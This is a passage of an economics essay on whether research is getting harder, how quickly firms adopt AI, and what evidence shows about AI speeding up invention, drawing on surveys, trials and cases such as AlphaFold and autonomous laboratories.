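They used the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite. Suppose that in the five years after a paper appears, ten later papers cite it or its sources. Six cite the paper but none of its sources, two cite both, and two cite only the sources. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. It would be −1 if all ten cited both, and 1 if all ten cited the paper but none of its sources, which would suggest that the paper had made its sources unnecessary.

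A paper with no references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no sources that the citing paper could also cite. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such entries produced most of the decline. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of 1, from the original histograms, but they remained in the analysis. Most of those patents had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues found the same pattern for papers in another database, SciSciNet.

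A check of 100 papers and 100 patents that databases listed as having no references found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. The databases had fewer such gaps for later years, so the average score fell. Without the entries that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when papers with no references are excluded. In the SciSciNet dataset without those papers, they found that the average paper's score fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, papers' scores still fell by 0.082, almost the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

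They also objected to the critics' data. About a fifth of the entries they could check weren't research, and the sample included 456 "For Dummies" guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the original database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some don't use citations, such as one that analysed the text of American patents. But Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so they aren't 105 independent confirmations. One study found no trend beyond noise between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors, though Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came earlier. Others found rising disruptiveness in fetal surgery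 and, after 2014, in AI research.

The decline is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers treat missing references. The index falls when later authors cite a paper's sources along with the paper, as one would expect if knowledge is cumulative, so the decline doesn't show that older work has stopped helping. One study found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same for six decades while the total number of papers grew. This resembles the pattern in chips, where it takes far more research than it once did to maintain a constant rate of progress.

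### Objections and newer estimates

Research might get harder within each product line while people keep opening up new ones, as they did when electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues answer that research productivity would then have held steady for the economy as a whole, but it fell by a factor of 41. They acknowledge that the search for new product lines could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products and the number looking for entirely new ones never grew. They consider this unlikely in a growing population.

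Their count of researchers has weaknesses too. The spending figure for the US economy includes books, music and films. It also leaves out research done abroad, even though American firms use foreign inventions. If early records missed some research, the increase in effort looks larger than it was. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge such problems but argue that reasonable corrections wouldn't reverse the result.

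The most important objection is that productivity growth may be a poor measure of what researchers produce, since regulation or weak competition can also slow it down. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. It matches patents to census records covering all private-sector American firms with employees. Across these firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, although important patents per dollar rose in that group too.

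Fort and colleagues also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 39 percent more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken over time. But the part of firms' growth that their patents don't explain declined. They suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers another possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell.

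Whether this contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends on how much each patent adds to technology. If each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, as ideas do in their definition, more patents per unit of research should mean that research productivity has risen. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock, patents per unit of research correspond to δ·*A*^φ in the growth law. Patents per unit of research can then rise while research productivity falls, as long as φ is between 0 and 1. In that case, the patent data support a positive φ but don't show that it reaches 1. Fort and colleagues caution that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates aren't causal.

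Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, ask why companies keep raising their research budgets if research productivity is falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that an extra dollar of accumulated research came to bring in about twice as much revenue as it had in the 1970s. They think companies have become better at finding ideas, but that rivals also make those ideas obsolete sooner.

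A company's return on research includes the customers it takes from competitors, so the return can double without society's technology improving any faster. Research budgets can also rise while research productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues point out that demand for better chips grew so fast that more research was worth paying for, even as each doubling of chip density became more expensive.

### What kept growth steady

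American productivity has kept growing partly because research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year. If that effort had stopped growing when productivity was rising by 1.5 percent a year, then with φ = −2.4, productivity growth would have fallen to half that rate after about 20 years and to a quarter after about 60. Measuring technology so that φ is 0.15 gives the same result, because technology then grows four times as fast but 1 − φ is only a quarter as large. If λ is 0.5, the first halving would have taken about 30 years. Under any of these assumptions, growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed constant.

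The strong claim could still be true if technology led to enough additional researchers. Research effort would have to grow 3.4 times as fast as productivity, in percentage terms, to keep growth constant, according to the estimate for the US economy, and faster than that for growth to accelerate. Part of the past increase in research effort came from a rise in the share of people working in research, and that share can't rise forever.

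The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues for more optimism. It agrees that ideas get harder to find but notes that growth has accelerated over the long run, so better ways of searching and growing resources for the search must usually have outweighed the difficulty. This is possible even if φ is below 1. For example, better farming fed more people, and some of them became inventors. But people in rich countries now tend to have fewer children, so higher productivity no longer brings more researchers in the same way.

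Better research tools wouldn't solve this problem. In the model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), more efficient research can speed up growth only for a while. A microscope, for example, has this temporary effect if discoveries get harder to make. For growth to keep accelerating, research effort itself would have to grow faster and faster, which might become possible if machines could do the work of researchers.

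## Does AI make other technologies easier to adopt?

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of tasks. The best known are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose or computer code. An agent is a model that also takes a series of actions, such as running other programs, without a person directing each one. A farmer could ask a model how to set up a soil sensor, and a firm could have an agent write the software that connects a new machine to its accounts. AI could thus make almost any other technology easier to adopt, but only for people who already use AI.

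### How AI itself spread

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people could use it in a browser on a phone or computer they already owned, because the model ran in data centres. Most users could start within a few minutes. This is another example of complementarity, since those devices made ChatGPT easier to adopt, as household wiring did for the washing machine.

A year later, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists later counts of 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* dates to late September. The number of users more than tripled in the first year and grew by half in the next. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself.

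Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, and ChatGPT took less than four, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But Facebook started in 2004, when only about a billion people were online. ChatGPT could spread faster partly because billions of people had bought phones and internet connections in the meantime.

Where people lack these things, AI has spread less. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in developing countries. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. Microsoft attributes the gap to unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills, which its *AI Diffusion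 Report* (2025) describes as building blocks of AI. The percentages are rough because Microsoft estimates them from its own usage data, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices, as it explains in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). If the percentages are about right, any help that AI gives with other technologies goes disproportionately to people who already have more of those technologies.

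### Why so many firms use AI and so few earn more from it

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. At the time, 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which is close to the share that did.

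Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said they used it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that this figure was about 30 percent soon after the Bureau broadened the question, and 41 percent by October 2026. Most of the first increase probably came from the new wording. Later that month, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK) reports that the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, although nobody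 has established that the new name caused the increase.

Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed. In the Census data, between 21 and 23 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees use AI. The US Chamber of Commerce found 66 percent among small businesses, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs found 86 percent, but it surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme, who are not typical small-business owners. Only 15 percent of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

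Larger companies also use AI widely but not deeply. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but the executives use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

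*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June. Nearly 90 percent said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, and 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating earnings to AI. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the business had grown from 38 to 44 percent.

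Both answers can be true. An employee who saves half an hour a day doesn't change the firm's earnings unless the firm sells more or spends less as a result. People may also overestimate how much time they save.

Light use of AI spreads quickly because one person can start alone. A bookkeeper can simply paste a letter into a chatbot. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs group pay nothing or less than $100 a month. But if the bookkeeper wants AI to pay invoices, the firm has to give it access to the accounts, correct years of inconsistent supplier records and decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. In Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026), the head of the accounting firm KPMG in the United States blames decades-old processes and unclean data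 for slow returns on AI. Only 9 percent of the 400 chief executives in KPMG's survey said AI had transformed their organisation so far.

### Skill and information

AI could make other technologies easier to adopt by lowering the barriers to using them. In the Chamber of Commerce's survey, the share of small businesses that use at least six technology platforms has nearly tripled since 2022, to 41 percent, and the share that use AI has nearly tripled since 2023. This is consistent with AI helping, but firms that like new technology would adopt both AI and other technologies anyway, and an AI tool may itself count as one of the six platforms. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving AI to a random half of a group of firms and comparing how many other technologies each half adopts.

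A randomised trial has tested one barrier, lack of skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people acquire skills that might be misused, but the trial also measures how much AI helps people with an unfamiliar technique. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

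The main outcome was whether participants completed three central tasks, including growing cells and joining pieces of DNA. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI dividing the completion rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about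 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped least where participants needed precise, correct details. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

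The comparison group had search engines, videos and read-only access to forums, so the trial measured what AI adds to the internet. Someone with no other source of information might benefit more. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

Lack of information is probably the barrier AI lowers most easily, because asking takes so little effort. OpenAI says that people make about one-fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as on Google, though it hasn't explained how it made the comparison. It also says that users increasingly look up products, health and money. So people turn to AI when deciding what to buy, but the number of queries doesn't show whether the answers were right or led anyone to adopt something new.

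### Custom software

Many businesses can't use a technology until someone writes software for their particular case. AI has changed programming more than most kinds of work, so this should be one of the first barriers it removes.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared their numbers of commits, or saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

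Much less of this work reached users. According to the trade publication LeadDev, developers with the newest agents produced 741 percent more lines of code, but only 65 percent more pull requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared program), and released only 20 percent more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

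They explain this with the work that people still have to do, and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number says how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. To see what 0.25 means, let *m* be the work done by AI and *h* the work done by people, and suppose that both matter equally and start at 1. Output is then

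$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,m^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI does twice as much and people do the same as before, output rises by 21 percent. If AI does ten times as much, output rises by 26 percent, and no further increase in AI's work adds more than a fraction of a percent. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much AI work would have more than tripled output. (The equal weights are only an illustration.)

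Code review is one human task that could hold up a release, as the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) suggests. But the elasticity describes how people and AI worked together in the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, and it would rise if developers came to trust agents to review code too.

App marketplaces also don't list the tools that companies write for themselves, which may be where cheaper programming matters most for adoption. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI. The share was 41 percent in the technology industry and 17 percent in the public and social sector. The survey doesn't establish whether the home-made versions worked as well. In the Goldman Sachs group, only 12 percent of AI users had custom-built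 AI tools.

These effects are becoming harder to measure with randomised trials. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to compare how fast developers work with and without AI. It considers the results unreliable, partly because more developers than before refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks those who refused probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would underestimate the speedup.

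### Old systems

Replacing an established technology can cost more than the new one is worth, as with the factories that kept their steam engines. In software, much of that cost is rewriting code that already works.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is a recent case in which AI cut this cost. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in a programming language called Zig. He later had stability problems that another language, Rust, is designed to prevent, but Bun had grown to 535,496 lines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to translate it, with nothing to show users in the meantime, so he planned to stay with Zig and imitate some of Rust's features. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether a new AI model could do the translation, and started by preparing for about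 three hours in conversation with it.

The translation worked well enough that Anthropic began shipping it in its programming tool, Claude Code, in June 2026. Sumner says the tool started 10 percent faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version.

This is direct evidence that AI can lead someone to adopt another technology, because Sumner had already rejected Rust as too expensive. But it is one case, and a favourable one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of the model. He had also created Bun, so he could judge the result, whereas a government agency with a 50-year-old payment system may have nobody left who knows why the code does what it does.

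Businesses sometimes avoid the problem because AI comes in software they already have. In the Goldman Sachs group, 54 percent of AI users have AI features in existing products, such as their accounting software. This makes AI itself easier to adopt, but it also gives businesses a reason to keep their old products.

### Reorganisation, trust and liability

There is less evidence that AI makes it easier to reorganise a business. So far, it has mostly been another technology that requires reorganisation. In McKinsey's survey, roughly 6 percent of respondents called AI's effect significant and credited it with at least 5 percent of operating earnings. Among other differences, their organisations had redesigned how work gets done, while others had added AI to existing routines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. But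 the pattern resembles that of electric motors, which did little for factories that kept their old layout.

Most firms haven't gone that far. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Redesigning work also requires managers to agree on who does what, which a model can't do for them even if it drafts the plan.

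AI can also make problems of trust and liability harder. Six in ten small businesses in the Chamber of Commerce's survey worry that differing state laws on privacy and AI will bring lawsuits and compliance costs. In the Goldman Sachs group, 74 percent of those using AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it. Someone who follows a model's advice on installing a medical device remains responsible for the patient, and the laboratory trial showed that confident advice can often be wrong.

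Hospitals can adopt AI widely and still keep experts in charge. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. That year, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better, a prediction he has since withdrawn.

### Will it take decades?

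The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that these human barriers will determine how fast AI changes the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their work, gives the timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

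Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that reads scans. A hospital then starts using the product. Finally, the hospital changes its routines, and the rules and laws around it change too. (Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" for this last step, not for the spread of a technology among users.) A better model can speed up the first two steps, but people have to carry out the others, and they may need years of experience before they trust a product with lives. What they learn then informs the next round of invention.

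In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees that adoption is slow where safety is critical and that test scores don't always reflect usefulness, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Second Thoughts compares with their essay, a laboratory avoids the later steps by developing superhuman AI in relative isolation from the rest of the economy. That possibility concerns how fast AI improves, so evidence on hospitals and small firms can't rule it out.

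Another reply is that more capable AI might be easier to adopt. Present-day AI does parts of a job, so a firm has to split the job up, pass work back and forth and check the results. An agent that could do the whole job might need much less of this. The firm could give it an account, a manager and a list of duties, as it would a new employee, and keep its other routines the same. Agents could also be copied, so a firm that had learned to work with one could quickly add a hundred.

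The reply is plausible for work done by reading, writing and using a computer, but it has two weaknesses. A firm that hires a person relies on that person's qualifications and legal responsibility, and it would need a substitute for both before leaving an AI agent unsupervised. And if the firm changed nothing else, it might gain as little from agents as the first factory owners to install electric motors gained from them.

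So far, the figures on deep use fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations that were scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of all organisations reporting any effect on earnings didn't change. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, a useful but not revolutionary gain. It could also be too early to tell, since firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it.

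The share of American businesses that use AI at all has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year, much faster than "decades" might suggest. If that growth continued in a straight line, nine in ten would use AI by about 2034. Electric motors took two decades to go from less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power to just over half. The comparison favors AI, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI for even one purpose in the past two weeks, while the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did.

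This evidence doesn't cover agents that can do whole jobs, because few firms had anything like them when they answered these surveys. If such agents need little reorganisation, smaller firms should benefit especially, since they have the fewest people to spare for redesigning their work. In McKinsey's survey, 22 percent of smaller organisations were scaling agents in 2026, the same share as the year before.

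## Does AI make new technologies easier to invent?

Inventors also use AI, and their use of it may matter more than most because an invention such as a better battery benefits everyone who later uses it, while an hour saved by a bookkeeper benefits one firm.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) distinguished robotics, which mainly automates work, from deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data. They argued that deep learning could become a general-purpose "method of invention", and found that research applying it to practical problems had become much more important since 2009. They expected companies to race for control of the best datasets, and suggested that sharing core datasets could make research more productive.

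### Signs of use and signs of invention

Baily and colleagues extended the argument to generative AI. In September 2025 they concluded that there was "substantial evidence" that it is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention. In the peer-reviewed version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), they call the evidence "suggestive". Their indicators measure quite different things:

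| Indicator | What they report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | About 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026 | Use |
| Products built on AI models | Coding assistants, robot software, agents | Invention, but without a count |
| Cost of training a model of a given size | Halved about every eight months through 2024 | Improvement of AI itself |
| AI-related patents | About 50% above their earlier level since 2019 | Invention of AI |
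| Requests to Anthropic's model Claude | Scientists' tasks make up 6.4%, though scientists are 0.9% of workers | Use |
| Companies' earnings calls | About 60 companies a quarter mention AI in connection with research | Interest |

The new products and falling costs are direct evidence of invention. Hardware has also improved, from a $349 graphics card that could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007 to a $299 card that could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 98 percent. These changes support calling AI a general-purpose technology, which has to keep improving and lead to new products, but they don't show that chemists who use AI discover more than those who don't.

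The patents are for AI technology, so they don't include inventions that people made with its help. The rise in patents began in 2018, a year after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The patent office usually takes about two years to grant a patent, so inventors must have applied for many of those patents before the transformer was public. This makes it harder to link the rise to the transformer, as Baily and colleagues do.

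The Claude figures are less precise than they look because Anthropic sorted millions of conversations by task without knowing the users' occupations, then divided each task equally among all occupations that officially include it. A student's statistics homework can therefore count partly as science. The tasks that Baily and colleagues consider most relevant to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 percent of all requests.

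The earnings-call measure counted companies whose executives used a term such as "machine learning" within ten words of a term such as "research". One of the paper's two examples is a forecast by an executive at the chip-design company Cadence, who said that applying AI to fields like biology might take five years or more.

Early versions of the paper by Baily and colleagues cited a direct measurement. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of materials discovered at a large company. Many people had already cited his study when MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The study therefore supports no conclusion about AI. Baily and colleagues removed the citation and wrote that credible evidence on the efficiency of research would be timely.

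Acharya, Shao and Xu found that firms that adopt AI increase their research spending and have higher productivity. They see AI as an investment that enables innovation. However, higher spending reflects more research effort and doesn't show that each researcher produces more results. Firms that already had good prospects may also be more likely to adopt AI.

### Where AI enters research

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They think AI can help at every stage but has so far helped most with design.

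Researchers first have to find out what others already know. According to a study cited by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 percent a year, so it doubles in less than a decade. One of their examples is BenchSci, a tool that searches millions of papers for antibodies that have worked in particular experiments.

A successful literature search can be mistaken for a discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. His site listed the problems as open only because he hadn't known of those papers. The search was useful because it recovered forgotten solutions, but it added no new mathematics.

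AI can also propose candidates, such as molecules that might become drugs, and predict how they will behave. Metallurgists use it to predict the properties of new alloys, so they need fewer experiments and slow simulations. Some researchers build a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular machine or organ, and test changes on it first. In mathematics, AI can write a proof in a form that another program can check.

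Much of this work requires code. In the figures that Baily and colleagues use, computer and mathematical occupations account for 37.2 percent of requests to Claude. A biologist who can get an analysis program in an hour can try ideas that weren't worth a week of programming.

AI has also begun to operate equipment. Physicists have used it to adjust the magnets that hold hot plasma in place in experimental fusion reactors. In a "self-driving laboratory", AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result helps AI choose the next one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that such a laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials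 was new. The robots had worked as intended, but the automated analysis had misidentified many of their products.

### What better predictions change

Inventors can combine existing technologies in far more ways than they can test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an inventor who ranks the possible combinations by their predicted chance of success and tests them in that order. The search ends when one works or when the next one's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test.

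Suppose a working drug is worth $100 million and each test costs $5 million. A test is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 5 percent. If 1 percent of the candidates work and the company can't tell which, it won't test any. Now suppose a better model identifies four candidates with chances of 30, 20, 10 and 6 percent, with each chance assuming that the earlier candidates have failed. The company has a 53 percent chance of finding a drug and needs 2.8 tests on average. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

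Better predictions reduce the number of tests in a search already under way, but they can also make new searches worthwhile. Laboratories may then need to do more testing, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not materialise without large investments in testing capacity. They see this as a reason for governments to support faster testing. A company that tests all its candidates at once finishes sooner but pays for tests that turn out unnecessary. If each test is quick, the company can test one candidate at a time and stop at the first success.

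Their 2019 model connects AI with the feedback exponent. If *A* is the stock of knowledge, one researcher has access to *A* to the power φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. This gives 2 to the power *A*^φ possible combinations. Most are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. In the model's simplest case, discoveries grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations:

$$\text{discoveries per researcher} = \beta \ln\!\left(2^{A^{\phi}}\right) = \beta \ln(2)\, A^{\phi}$$

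This is the earlier growth law with λ = 1, and φ is again the feedback exponent. The constant β (beta) measures how well researchers turn combinations into discoveries.

An AI tool that doubles β doubles the rate of discovery, but percentage growth later falls back because φ is still below 1. A tool that raises φ has a lasting effect on growth. If the number of researchers grows 1 percent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.55 would raise long-run growth from 2 to 2.2 percent a year. Such a tool has to become more useful as knowledge accumulates. With 10,000 items of knowledge, the higher φ gives a researcher access to 158 items instead of 100, and with a million, about 2,000 instead of 1,000. Search tools might work this way, but the model is theoretical and isn't evidence that any of them do.

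If discoveries grew faster than the logarithm of the number of combinations, the model could produce explosive growth. In their 2026 paper, Agrawal and colleagues call explosive growth "trivial" to produce in such models and consider only steady growth. They would regard even a doubling of long-run growth, from 2 to 4 percent, as transformational. They also assume that human judgment will remain necessary for perhaps ten years, especially where data are scarce.

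A good prediction doesn't necessarily come with an explanation. Baily and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules. The model could choose suitable moves even in positions that weren't in its training data, so the researchers concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game. Others think it had learned a collection of rules of thumb. The difference matters for science, because rules of thumb can fail in new situations and don't amount to a law of nature. But inventors can manage without a law for a while, as the builders of steam engines did.

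### Results that others have checked

The best-established success is in biology, where AI can predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict proteins' shapes from their amino acids. The organisers compared the predictions with unpublished experimental results, so no competitor could have looked up the answers. Many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while biologists had determined roughly 200,000 structures by experiment. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

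AlphaFold also depended on earlier work. It learned from protein structures that biologists had been collecting in a public database since 1971, the kind of data sharing that Cockburn and colleagues recommend. Few fields have such a database, so AI may not do as well elsewhere.

*AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025) found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures to databases, so the predictions don't seem to have made experiments unnecessary. Medical articles were also about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold. These measures are much closer to invention than counts of conversations with Claude. But laboratories chose whether to use AlphaFold, and those that did may have been more productive anyway. A citation in a medical article also doesn't show that the research led to a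 treatment.

Mathematics should be the easiest field to check AI's work in, because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check that every step follows from the previous ones. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, and that the result is new and worth knowing. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians haven't had time to review so many manuscripts.

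Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026), but there is a dispute over who deserves the credit. A group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Even if the discovery is real, measuring Claude's contribution would require knowing how much longer the scientists would have needed without it.

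Agents can now do much of the practical work of computer science research. In 2024 the company Sakana introduced The AI Scientist, an agent whose developers said it could write a publishable paper for as little as $15. Baily and colleagues report that when outside researchers tested it, 5 of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave much newer agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the comparison suggests that the main difficulty is now producing research that experts accept, rather than writing working code.

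### More papers, fewer topics

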